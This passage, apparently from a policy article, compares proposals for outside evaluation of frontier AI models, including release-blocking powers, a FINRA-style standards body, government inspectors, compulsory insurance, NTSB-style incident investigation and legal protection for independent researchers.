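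TechNet objects to duplication, since Ohio and Connecticut have pursued their own schemes. California's July amendments partly addressed this objection by requiring the new standards commission to accept, where practicable, audits that companies prepared for similar requirements elsewhere.

Delay is a more serious drawback, and developers disagree about how much delay a law should impose. OpenAI proposed requiring a federal centre to test the most capable models before release, but without the power to block them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that this would make the check weakest when the centre was busiest. She suggests giving the centre a limited extension instead. Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a release, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

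*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is private and can fine brokers or expel them from the industry. An AI version could have real power without being a government agency, but the developers would presumably pay for it.

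Developers generally accept outside evaluation, but they differ over whether a bad result should stop them. Delay is a drawback of any check that can stop a release, whoever performs it. The delay is justified only where the possible harm is very large, which is a reason to set high thresholds and short deadlines.

### Four alternatives to licensed evaluators

| Alternative | What it avoids | Main weakness |
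|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors | Auditors who depend on the developer for work | Political pressure, and competition with developers for staff |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | An official verdict on whether a model is safe | Pays for harm afterwards, and cannot cover the worst catastrophes |
| Investigation of incidents | The need to agree on acceptable risk in advance | Starts only after something has gone wrong |
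| Legal protection for unlicensed researchers | Official control over who may test and publish | Gives no access to unreleased models or internal records |

Khan makes a good case for government inspectors. Governments usually turn to private assessors when they have too many cases to handle themselves, but there are only about five leading American developers. Government inspectors could also use classified intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks. But they would be hard to recruit, because many of the people who can do this work are employed by the developers, which pay far more. Hiring them would bring back the conflicts of interest that critics see in private evaluators.

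Insurers have a reason to heed evaluators' findings, but the richest developers can do without insurance unless a law requires it. American nuclear law requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and share in losses above it, but it also caps their total liability, so the public bears part of the risk. Insurance suits AI accidents that are costly but survivable, though paying damages would not undo a pandemic that a model had helped someone start.

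In aviation, investigators have legal powers without being regulators. The National Transportation Safety Board can compel evidence but cannot fine an airline or ground its aircraft. When it sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must reply in writing within 90 days. People suing over a crash may not use the board's report as evidence, so companies have one less reason to withhold the truth. A similar body for AI could have demanded the OpenAI training records that METR and Redwood never saw, without first showing that the company had broken a rule. But it would need to hear about incidents, and SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report that one.

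Protecting unlicensed researchers from lawsuits and account bans is the cheapest of the four options, and it addresses the fear that licensing will shut out critics. It would also work alongside licences. If an official auditor approved a flawed model, outsiders could expose the mistake, as the West Virginia engineers did with Volkswagen.
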